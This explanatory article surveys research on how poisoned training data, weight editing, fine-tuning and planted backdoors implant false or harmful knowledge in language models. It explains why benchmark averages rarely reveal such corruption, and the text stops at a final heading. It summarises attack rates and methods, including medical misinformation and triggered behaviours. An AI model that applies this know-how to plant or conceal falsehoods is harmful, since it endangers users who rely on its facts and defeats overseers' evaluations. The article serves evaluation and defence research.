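# Why capability benchmarks fail to detect corrupted knowledge in trained models

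## What a benchmark score reports and what counts as corrupted knowledge

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The model can then answer questions about medicine, law or history without looking anything up. Researchers measure how much it knows with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of correct answers.

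A high benchmark score does not show that a model's knowledge is sound. In several recent experiments, researchers made models state particular falsehoods, some of them dangerous to anyone who believed them, while scores on standard knowledge tests hardly changed. The explanation begins with how a model learns a fact and what a benchmark score averages.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model learns facts indirectly, by training on text. For each passage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the words that actually follow slightly more probable. After enough text about France, "Paris" is the most probable continuation of "The capital of France is". *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models store such associations largely in their feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately.

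In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training on half-trained copies of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the right words jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model retained only what was left of many such jumps. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. Variety matters more for using a fact than for reciting it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that had seen one sentence repeatedly did clearly worse on questions that required applying the fact than models trained on varied restatements and examples.

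Models know facts to different degrees. They encode common facts strongly and rare ones weakly, and some stored facts appear only when a researcher samples many answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) explains. Models can also gain facts and later lose them. In an example from *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for inspecting the internals of models at different stages of training, a small model ranked "Paris" first as the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000 but third by step 143,000.

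This procedure does not check whether the text is true. If the text had "Berlin" in place of "Paris", the same arithmetic would raise the probability of "Berlin" instead.

### What accuracy averages over

The best-known knowledge benchmark is MMLU, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, and 14,079 of them make up the test itself. In one item (a single test question), a man has low blood calcium after surgery for thyroid cancer, and the test-taker must pick which of four blood vessels the surgeon damaged.

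To score a model, the researchers give it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the item with its options A to D, and the word "Answer:". They read off the probability the model assigns to each of the four letters and count the highest as its answer. Blind guessing earns 25%. If $x_i$ is 1 when the model gets item $i$ right and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ items

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

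Every item has the same weight in this sum, so a wrong answer about a fatal drug interaction lowers the score as much as a wrong answer about marketing.

The score also doesn't reflect how strongly the model prefers an option. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a steady rise in the model's probability for the correct option doesn't improve the score until that option overtakes the others. Likewise, if the probability of the correct option falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other option passes 0.4, the item still counts as 1.

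Benchmark suites make many choices about how to calculate a score. Some, for example, average within groups of tasks and then across the groups, which changes how much a single item weighs. Qian and colleagues compared two setups that differed in several such choices and got largely opposite rankings of the same six Norwegian models. The scoring method matters even on a single benchmark. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1% because the scorer looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it. That kind of failure is easy to spot, but a reader comparing scores from different reports could mistake the two-point spread among the sound methods for a difference in knowledge.

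### Corrupted knowledge and how it arises

Corrupted knowledge means specific false claims that a model states or acts on, in place of true ones, because of training or weight changes. The kind that matters most for benchmarks is targeted (particular claims have changed, rather than quality falling overall), narrow (the claims are few compared with everything the model has learned), and high-harm (someone who relied on them could be seriously hurt). A wrong maximum dose for a common drug meets all three criteria.

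Researchers often use harmless errors, such as a false capital city or a wrong oven temperature, as stand-ins for harmful ones, so readers have to infer the harm by analogy. The 2025 medical poisoning study by Alber and colleagues is an exception, because it used a blinded clinical review to judge the harm in generated passages.

**Poisoned training data.** Data poisoning places false or manipulated text where a developer will collect it. Earlier work focused on well-known sources such as Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the comment sections of ordinary websites. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in stored copies with their own text and processed the pages as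 the open corpus Dolma 3 does. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the insertions, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

That is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl, and comment sections may have defences that a stored page doesn't show. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites.

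They also trained small models on text that favoured one brand over another. At the highest dose, before instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant), their largest model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The evidence that planted comments can reach a corpus is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change a finished assistant.

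Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

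This result concerns triggers, which are cues in the prompt that activate planted behaviour. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. In further experiments, a trigger made the model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not plant any false facts. The number may not carry over to false facts, because little else in the corpus conflicts with an arbitrary trigger phrase, whereas every document that gives the true dose of a drug contradicts a false one. They also left open whether triggers planted this early would survive the full training of a commercial assistant.

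In model editing, someone with access to a model's weights changes them directly to replace one stored association with another. Developers want this technique for correcting outdated facts cheaply, but it works equally well for inserting false ones. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a common editing method to a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and the rate at which it gave the injected answers rose from 22% to 99%. They conclude that malicious edits leave general question answering largely intact. However, the same method scored only 42% on their measure of side effects on other facts, so an edit intended to be narrow may affect other facts too. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) questions whether such edits alter what the model represents, since they may merely exploit shortcuts that lead to the desired output.

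Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on many synthetic articles and textbook passages that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is about 350°F).

The text need not be synthetic. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires in which people claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The people who wrote these posts in January 2020 were presumably not trying to mislead a language model. Corruption therefore does not require an attacker, and "targeted" describes the effect on the model.

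### What corrupted knowledge is not

A model can be wrong in many other ways, and some of them look the same from outside.

Ignorance is the simplest case. The training text rarely or never mentioned a fact, so the model has no firm answer to give. A model with corrupted knowledge has a firm but false answer.

Hallucination overlaps more with corruption. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent output that is factually wrong or lacks support. By that definition, a corrupted model's false dose is also a hallucination. But the definition covers only the output itself, and corruption depends on where that output came from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces ordinary hallucinations to statistical error in training and argues that they persist because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. These hallucinations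 can occur even if no document asserts the falsehood.

Of the effects that resemble corrupted knowledge, forgetting is the most likely to mislead an experimenter, because further training on any text can erode what a model knew before. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on false capital cities, its MMLU accuracy fell 4.39 points. A clean control, given the same training with true statements in place of the false ones, lost nearly as much. The poisoned model ended only 0.31 points below the control, with a 95% interval from 0.855 below to 0.235 above, so nearly all of the drop came from the extra training rather than the false statements. A planted answer can also survive the loss of other abilities. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) kept training models on poisoned text until they could no longer write a coherent justification, but the planted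 answer remained.

Outdated facts are claims that were true, or the best advice available, when somebody wrote the training text. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, assembled 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed and found that all eight models relied on outdated answers. Showing a model the new guidance does not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), one small model given the updated text recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in 58.5%.

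Benchmark contamination damages the test, because questions leak into the training data and the model recalls the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, along with their answers, while a comparable DeepSeek model could reproduce none. Contamination raises a score without adding knowledge. It could plausibly also hide corrupted knowledge, since a model that has memorised a question may answer it correctly even if it gets the same fact wrong elsewhere.

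### Hard cases

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a European urology guideline that dropped its recommendations of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. A model that still recommends the drug for that cancer could harm a patient. By the definition above, its knowledge is outdated rather than corrupted, because no later training replaced a truth with a falsehood. If someone fine-tuned an up-to-date model on documents that restored the old advice, the same recommendation would be corruption. The distinction matters for finding the cause and the remedy, but it hardly matters to a patient, and the same question would expose either problem.

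Contested claims are harder to classify. Graf and colleagues planted text stating that Boeing is a better manufacturer than Airbus for cargo airlines. That claim has no settled truth to displace, so a model that has picked up the preference is biased, and perhaps manipulated, but not corrupted in the sense used here. The same passage also stated that most top cargo carriers use Boeing aircraft exclusively, which anyone can check. The definition therefore applies to individual claims rather than whole passages, and it excludes slant. Excluding slant is a limitation, but a tolerable one here, because a knowledge test needs an answer key and slant has none.

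The last case is a falsehood that a model repeats only when the prompt suggests it. A model's "belief" here means a stable disposition to assert a claim and act on it across different wordings and tasks, with no assumption about inner experience. Slocum and colleagues take a similar view, drawing on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and measure how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, which they call belief depth. They also tried implanting claims by prompt alone, using the most persuasive instructions they could generate. The models used the false claims in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. This is suggestibility, because the disposition is not stable and the weights have not changed.

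A planted trigger can produce very similar behaviour, since the model again states the falsehood only when the prompt contains the right words. It still counts as corruption, because training put the falsehood in the weights and the prompt only triggers it. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can give the same prompt to a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If that copy repeats the falsehood just as readily, the prompt is the cause.

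## Experiments in which corrupted models kept their scores

To show that a corrupted model kept its score, an experimenter has to confirm outside the benchmark that the corruption took hold, then compare the model's score with another model's. Studies differ most in which model they compare against, and the choice can reverse the result. Some used the model as it was before any tampering, while others used a control trained the same way but without the corruption.

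### Early tests measured fluency

By 2024 researchers could plant a false medical fact in a model, but they judged side effects mostly by how well the model still handled ordinary text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited a single layer of open models such as GPT-J, changing about 1.1% of the weights. Their test set contained 1,025 false biomedical statements. To illustrate the danger, they describe a model that gives twice the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), enough to risk liver damage.

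The researchers confirmed the corruption in several ways. After an attack, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose sharply, even when they reworded the prompt. They also had the model write freely about other aspects of the altered fact, and its answers were closer in meaning to the false statement than before the attack. One edited model described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

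To check for side effects, Han and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts general text. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

and lower is better. A model that always hesitated evenly between 20 tokens, one of them right, would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity did not change after the attacks, and Han and colleagues took this to mean that general performance was intact. That is a lot to rest on perplexity. It averages over every token of the test text, and very few of those tokens depend on a particular medical fact.

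Han and colleagues seem to have planted the 1,025 false facts one at a time, since they report probabilities before and after each attack, averaged over the test set. If so, they found that a single false fact leaves perplexity unchanged, which is unsurprising.

In another experiment, they wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the US medical licensing examination, and used them to alter a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions, so corrupting the facts that an exam covers can change a model's answers. But almost two thirds of the answers stayed the same, perhaps because some edits failed or because the model could reach its answer another way.

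Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) also relied on text quality in their case study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. They made BioGPT, a biomedical model, insert chosen drug names into answers about breast cancer care. In one example, the model was meant to suggest mesna instead of Tylenol for pain. They call the inserted name a trigger word, although here it is part of the answer. They confirmed the attack by counting how often the planted names appeared in the model's answers.

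Das and colleagues then scored the answers for fluency, coherence and closeness to a reference answer. When they had poisoned the model through fine-tuning, its answers scored about as well as clean ones. When they had edited the weights directly, its answers were less coherent and scored worse. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who measured how well an edited model predicted ordinary text. Das and colleagues used a separate model to judge how natural the edited model's own answers were, and an edited model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A clinician would care more about whether the model's medical knowledge was still correct than about either measure.

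### Medical benchmarks on poisoned models

Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, using the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They added AI-generated medical misinformation and found a significantly greater risk of medical harm when it made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team. One of the team's examples of misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes the attack as a simulation.

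The evidence of harm came from the blinded clinical review of the models' output. Tian and Rizoiu note that the study also included matched models trained without the poison. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. Yet the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to identify the poisoned ones. The team instead checked a model's output against a graph of known biomedical relationships.

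This is the best-known result on the subject, and its design has two strengths. The corruption entered through pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large corpus, and people with medical training judged the harm directly. However, the effect was modest. The 4.8% rise means that the model gave dangerous answers somewhat more often, not that it reliably asserted a particular falsehood.

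The result is about models trained on a poisoned version of the Pile. NYU Langone describes the team as injecting misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but that wording is imprecise, since no outside team can repeat the pretraining of GPT-4 on an altered corpus.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues from this finding that a good benchmark score cannot by itself serve as a primary sign of safety. This conclusion follows even from a modest effect, provided the harm was real and the scores did not reveal it.

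In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, to give bad advice on three medical tasks: to discourage vaccination, to recommend dangerous drug combinations, and to order unnecessary tests. For each task, they also fine-tuned a control model on sound answers.

On notes from real hospital patients, the clean control recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned model in 20.4%. Recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Yang and colleagues then tested both models on three medical question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the poisoned model's accuracy minus the clean control's, in percentage points.

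| Planted advice | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | −3.06 | −3.70 | −2.00 |
| Recommend dangerous drug combinations | −0.63 | −1.34 | −6.50 |
| Order unnecessary tests | +1.26 | +0.34 | +2.70 |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as on the same level. That holds for most of the nine comparisons, but the losses of 6.50 points on PubMedQA and 3.70 on MedMCQA are each more than three times their standard error, if the two scores in each pair are treated as independent. Someone who had both models could reasonably have become suspicious.

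Ranking the models by benchmark loss would not have ranked them by danger. The model that recommended dangerous drug combinations in most cases lost less than a point on MedQA, and the one that ordered needless scans scored slightly better than its control on all three benchmarks. However, the experiment measured recommendations, so it provides direct evidence about harmful advice but only indirect evidence about corrupted knowledge. A model may learn to advise against a vaccine without coming to hold false beliefs about what the vaccine does.

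### Planted habits that no question asks about

The widest comparison of scores comes from a non-medical study, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were creative pieces, such as a poem written to a given title, in which the researchers had planted a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The planted item was either a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America.

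The researchers confirmed the attack by searching new poems for the planted words. In the set-up where each model was most vulnerable, 11 of the 12 models included the words in more than 70% of their poems, and the twelfth included them in 57.1%. On unrelated tasks, the words appeared in about 0.5% of outputs on average.

For the benchmark comparison, Sun and colleagues used models that had learned to put the year 1997 into their poems. They ran MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. This gave 36 pairs of scores from before and after fine-tuning. The mean change, ignoring direction, was 1.0 percentage point. The largest was a 3.4-point improvement by Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge, from 60.3% to 63.7%. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues say that benchmark scores dropped by at most one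 point, but this confuses the mean with the maximum, since Gemma-2-9B lost 2.4 points on HellaSwag.

Nearly half of the scores rose, which Sun and colleagues attribute to random fluctuation. The changes look less random on each benchmark separately, since scores fell on MMLU for nine of the 12 models and rose on ARC-Challenge for nine of the 12. Perhaps fine-tuning on this set of ordinary tasks slightly lowers MMLU scores and slightly raises ARC-Challenge scores, regardless of what the poems contain. Twelve related models are too few to tell. A control fine-tuned on clean data would have helped, but Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models only with the originals.

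In a side experiment, the benchmarks could not distinguish a successful attack from a failed one in at least one model. Most models in the study were trained with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When training updated all the weights instead, the attack mostly failed. For Qwen-2-7B, the average success rate was 2.1%, compared with more than 40% with LoRA, yet the two versions scored within 0.8 points of each other on all three benchmarks. For Gemma-2-9B, the difference on HellaSwag was larger, at 2.6 points.

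These models had all learned a habit in creative writing rather than anything false about 1997, and a multiple-choice question about chemistry would not reveal that habit. *PoisonForge* is good evidence that a small amount of tampering can change a model's behaviour on one task without general damage. It is weak evidence about false beliefs, because these could in principle affect any question that depends on them.

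The same limit applies to backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger activates. Souly and colleagues took a model with 142,000 steps of clean training and trained it for five poisoned steps, then another 995 clean ones. They found no significant difference between this model and the original on standard benchmarks. Since benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, any change in score would have come from side effects of the training. The result is therefore little evidence about whether benchmarks would detect a falsehood that needs no trigger.

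### What a clean control changes

The MMLU comparison by Tian and Rizoiu comes closest to a direct test, because they planted plain falsehoods and trained a matched control on the truth. If $A_0$, $A_C$ and $A_P$ are the accuracies of the base, clean and poisoned models, then

$$A_P - A_0 = (A_C - A_0) + (A_P - A_C).$$

The number in the first bracket is the effect of further training on any text of this kind, and the number in the second is the falsehood's additional effect. Tian and Rizoiu made the same comparison for two false claims, that the capital of Spain is Beijing and that the spleen is on the right side of the body (it is on the left). They repeated the Spain comparison with five solved examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the differences come from unrounded scores.

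| False claim and prompt | Base | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned minus base | Poisoned minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain, no examples | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 | −4.39 | −0.31 |
| Capital of Spain, five examples | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 | +0.01 | −1.16 |
| Side of the spleen, no examples | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 | −8.01 | −0.21 |

The clean control model's score also dropped, so a tester who treated the drop in the first row as a sign of corruption would have flagged both models as corrupted. Without the control, the benchmark would appear to have detected the corruption.

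The 0.31-point gap could be due to chance. Tian and Rizoiu used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. The clean model got 768 of these right and the poisoned model 724. If the falsehood had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 27% of the time (p = 0.266). The gap is small even though the models differed on 1,492 questions, more than a tenth of the test, because nearly all of the differences cancelled out.

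With five examples in the prompt, the control has the opposite effect. The poisoned model scored the same as the base model, so a before-and-after comparison would have found no change, but the clean control gained more than a point. The gap between the two trained models was 1.16 points (95% interval 0.66 to 1.65), far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Training on the falsehood may therefore have lowered the poisoned model's score relative to the control. Tian and Rizoiu ran this analysis only after seeing the first results, and it rests on one pair of models, so it needs follow-up before it can be treated as a finding.

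The control can be unreliable. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the Spain experiment with two more random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training data. In one repetition the gap was again about a third of a point. In the other, the clean model scored only 61.07%, leaving the poisoned model more than ten points ahead. The false belief about Beijing is unlikely to explain that lead. The three spleen pairs were steadier, with gaps between 0.04 and 0.21 points.

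The scoring method also affected the result. The clean model was biased toward the letter D, which it chose on 40.6% of questions, compared with 28.8% for the poisoned model. The poisoned model scored 0.48 points higher than the clean model when Tian and Rizoiu rotated the order of the options and averaged the accuracies, but 2.45 points lower when they averaged the probabilities for each option before picking an answer. The figure of −0.31 is thus one of several defensible results, which differ in sign, and none is large enough to be noticeable without a control.

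The spleen experiment shows the clearest contrast between a score and a corrupted belief. On 12 questions about the spleen's position that were not in the training text, the clean model always preferred the true answer and the poisoned model always preferred the false one. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 test questions mention the spleen, and only two are about its position. The poisoned model answered both correctly, so even the questions about the corrupted fact did not detect the change. The model may have learned those particular questions in some other way.

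### A benchmark that did move

The main evidence on the other side comes from *ToxScreen*, in which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted backdoors from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, others made it label harmful prompts as safe, and a third group made its tone strongly negative. In a variant of the third group, called entity steering, mentioning a particular famous person triggered hostile text about them. To confirm that a backdoor worked, the researchers compared the model's behaviour with and without the trigger.

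Each configuration also had a clean control, trained on the same mixture without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the control, as did accuracy on each of ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns). Accuracy on the fourth, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, moved by up to 10%. It fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in models trained to be negative.

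A consistent split by type of attack is unlikely to be noise. Perhaps a model with gloomier output is less likely to endorse popular myths, while a model trained to comply is more likely to accept the premise of a misleading question. This is conjecture, but it would fit another result. Some of the anti-refusal models complied with many harmful requests even without the trigger, so the training had changed their behavior in general, not only their response to the trigger.

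Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use basic monitoring of this kind to flag tampering. That is difficult in their own scenario, because the 10% shift is measured against a clean version of the model, and their defender has no trusted clean version. The defender also lacks the training data, but can inspect the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about.

A defender could instead compare the model's score with the published score of the original model, but the difference would include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Those effects can be large. Tian and Rizoiu's clean models lost between 4 and 16 points on MMLU. TruthfulQA may be more or less stable than that, and until somebody measures its normal variation, a shift of 10% has no clear meaning. The direction of the shift doesn't help either, because it depends on the attack. A rise is especially easy to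 overlook, since few people would investigate a model for becoming more truthful.

The pattern across benchmarks is more promising than any single score. Among the models in *ToxScreen*, it is unusual for the TruthfulQA result to change sharply while the others stay about the same, and a defender can look for this pattern without a matched control. The defender would still need a reference group, such as a few dozen benign fine-tunes of the same base model, to find out how often the pattern occurs in uncorrupted models. It surely occurs in some, because developers often train models to be more careful about facts, which should affect TruthfulQA more than a test of pronouns. The pattern could therefore justify a closer look at a model, but it could not show what was wrong with it.

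Training a clean control after the fact is rarely an option, because it requires knowing which documents to leave out, and anyone who knows that has already found the corruption. A developer is better placed than an outside auditor because it has earlier versions of the model and records of the data, but an earlier version is still a base model, not a matched control.

Most of the models in *ToxScreen* learned a tone or a willingness to comply from training mixtures in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. A false drug dose is a much narrower change. Nothing in these results suggests that such a change would affect a benchmark about popular misconceptions.

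### From small models to the largest

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. Tian and Rizoiu ran MMLU on a nine-billion-parameter model, and Han and colleagues' exam experiment used one with eight billion. Outside teams can afford to train matched pairs of models this size, but not to pretrain matched pairs of the largest commercial systems.

Model size made little difference to the scores within the range researchers have tested. In *PoisonForge*, the average change on the three benchmarks was 0.6 points for the smallest model and 0.9 for the largest, with no clear trend between them. Attack success did not depend reliably on size either. Results were more erratic in *ToxScreen*, where the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked on 83% of triggered prompts in the one-billion-parameter model but only 8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Entity steering,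 however, reached 100% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Whether a large model can be corrupted is a separate question from whether a benchmark would reveal the corruption. The second depends largely on which questions the benchmark contains. If only two of 14,042 questions concern the position of the spleen, that is true whatever the model's size. This part of the argument should therefore apply to the largest models too, although a more capable model may connect its facts more tightly. Tighter connections might spread a planted falsehood to related questions, which lowers the score more, or might equally make the falsehood easier to reject. The experiments here don't show which effect is more likely.

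It is much less certain whether narrow falsehoods can get into the largest models. The GPT-4o results show that fine-tuning can change a commercial model's medical advice while most of its scores stay close to a control's. But Yang and colleagues trained the poisoned models entirely on bad answers, after OpenAI had finished its own training. A falsehood planted in web text would have to persist despite true documents that contradict it and later training of the kind that removed most of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' small models.

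## How an average hides a few wrong answers

Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body. MMLU has two questions about the spleen's position, and missing both would have lowered the model's score by 0.014 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance. The same arithmetic applies to any benchmark that reports an average.

### Dilution

Suppose that $k$ of a benchmark's $N$ items touch a corrupted claim, and that the corruption lowers the model's chance of answering each of them correctly by $d$ on average. If nothing else changes, the expected fall in accuracy is

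$$\Delta = \frac{kd}{N}.$$

If the model always answered those items correctly before the corruption and never does afterwards, $d = 1$. Usually $d$ is smaller. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so if the model used to answer these items correctly 60% of the time, $d$ cannot exceed 0.6. The corruption may also have no effect on an item on the right topic, as happened with both spleen questions.

Whether anyone could notice the fall depends on how much the score varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For items marked right or wrong, with accuracy $p$, it is

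$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

MedQA's US test set has $N = 1{,}273$ questions in the style of the medical licensing examination. If a model gets 60% of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1273} = 0.0137$, or 1.37 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 57.3% to 62.7%. If three answers change from right to wrong, the score falls by $3/1273$, or 0.24 points, about a sixth of one standard error. About 34 answers would have to change this way for the score to fall to the bottom of that interval.

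The true uncertainty is often larger than this formula gives, because many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, and a model that gets one wrong tends to get others in the group wrong too. For DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups and 0.44 points without doing so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

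Dividing the fall in accuracy by the standard error shows how visible the corruption is:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}} = \frac{kd}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Irrelevant items increase $N$ without increasing $k$, so they make the corruption harder to detect. Scoring only the relevant subject therefore helps somewhat. MMLU's anatomy section has 135 items, including both questions about the spleen's position. Changing those two answers from right to wrong would lower the anatomy score by 1.5 points, against a standard error of about 4.2 points. The drop is about a third of the standard error, which is roughly ten times the ratio for the full benchmark but still much too small to detect. In the actual experiment, the clean model answered 84 of the 135 items correctly and the poisoned model answered 85.

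### Whether any question touches the false claim

The calculation so far assumes that some items touch the corrupted claim. Often none will. Suppose that a share $q$ of the claims in some domain is corrupted and that a benchmark's designers pick $N$ claims from the domain at random, writing one item for each. Each item misses the corrupted claims with probability $1-q$, so the chance that all of them miss is

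$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}.$$

The table shows this calculation for one corrupted claim in 10,000. The smallest size, 246 items, is the average per MMLU subject. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the standard error assumes 60% accuracy.

| Items | Chance that none touches a corrupted claim | Expected number that do | Effect of one flipped item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
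| 246 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.41 | 3.12 |
| 1,273 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.079 | 1.37 |
| 14,042 | 25% | 1.4 | 0.0071 | 0.41 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 3.0 | 0.0033 | 0.28 |

A benchmark the size of MedQA would usually miss the corruption. One the size of MMLU would probably include an affected question, but one additional wrong answer would lower the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The 25% figure is also too optimistic for MMLU, because most of its subjects are outside any one domain.

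Few real benchmarks are random samples of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. About two fifths relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to obtain.

People who write medical examinations favour facts that every doctor should know, so a common drug's maximum dose may appear in several questions even if it is one claim among 10,000. If that claim is false, the formula understates the chance that a question will test it. But examiners also leave out whole areas. If nobody has written a question about a newer drug, the test will miss any false claim about it, and adding more questions from the same source will not help. MMLU and MedQA are also public, so anyone who plants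 a falsehood can check whether a question covers it.

Asking several questions about the same fact also has mixed effects. If 1,273 questions came in groups of five, each group about a single fact, they would cover only about 255 facts, and the chance of missing the corruption would rise from 88% to 97%. In the remaining 3% of cases, though, the model could get all five questions about a corrupted fact wrong.

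The choice of items affects even ordinary comparisons between models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on half of the items in each of five benchmarks. They kept the items on which model families, such as Llama and Qwen, differed least after adjusting for overall ability. On MMLU, this reversed the order of 40.7% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other. The typical figure was 16.3% when they picked half the items at random with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Three other benchmarks gave similar results, but WinoGrande showed no difference between the two ways of choosing. A one-point gap between two models can depend on which questions are included, and a few flipped items change a score by much less than a point.

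### Comparing two models on the same questions

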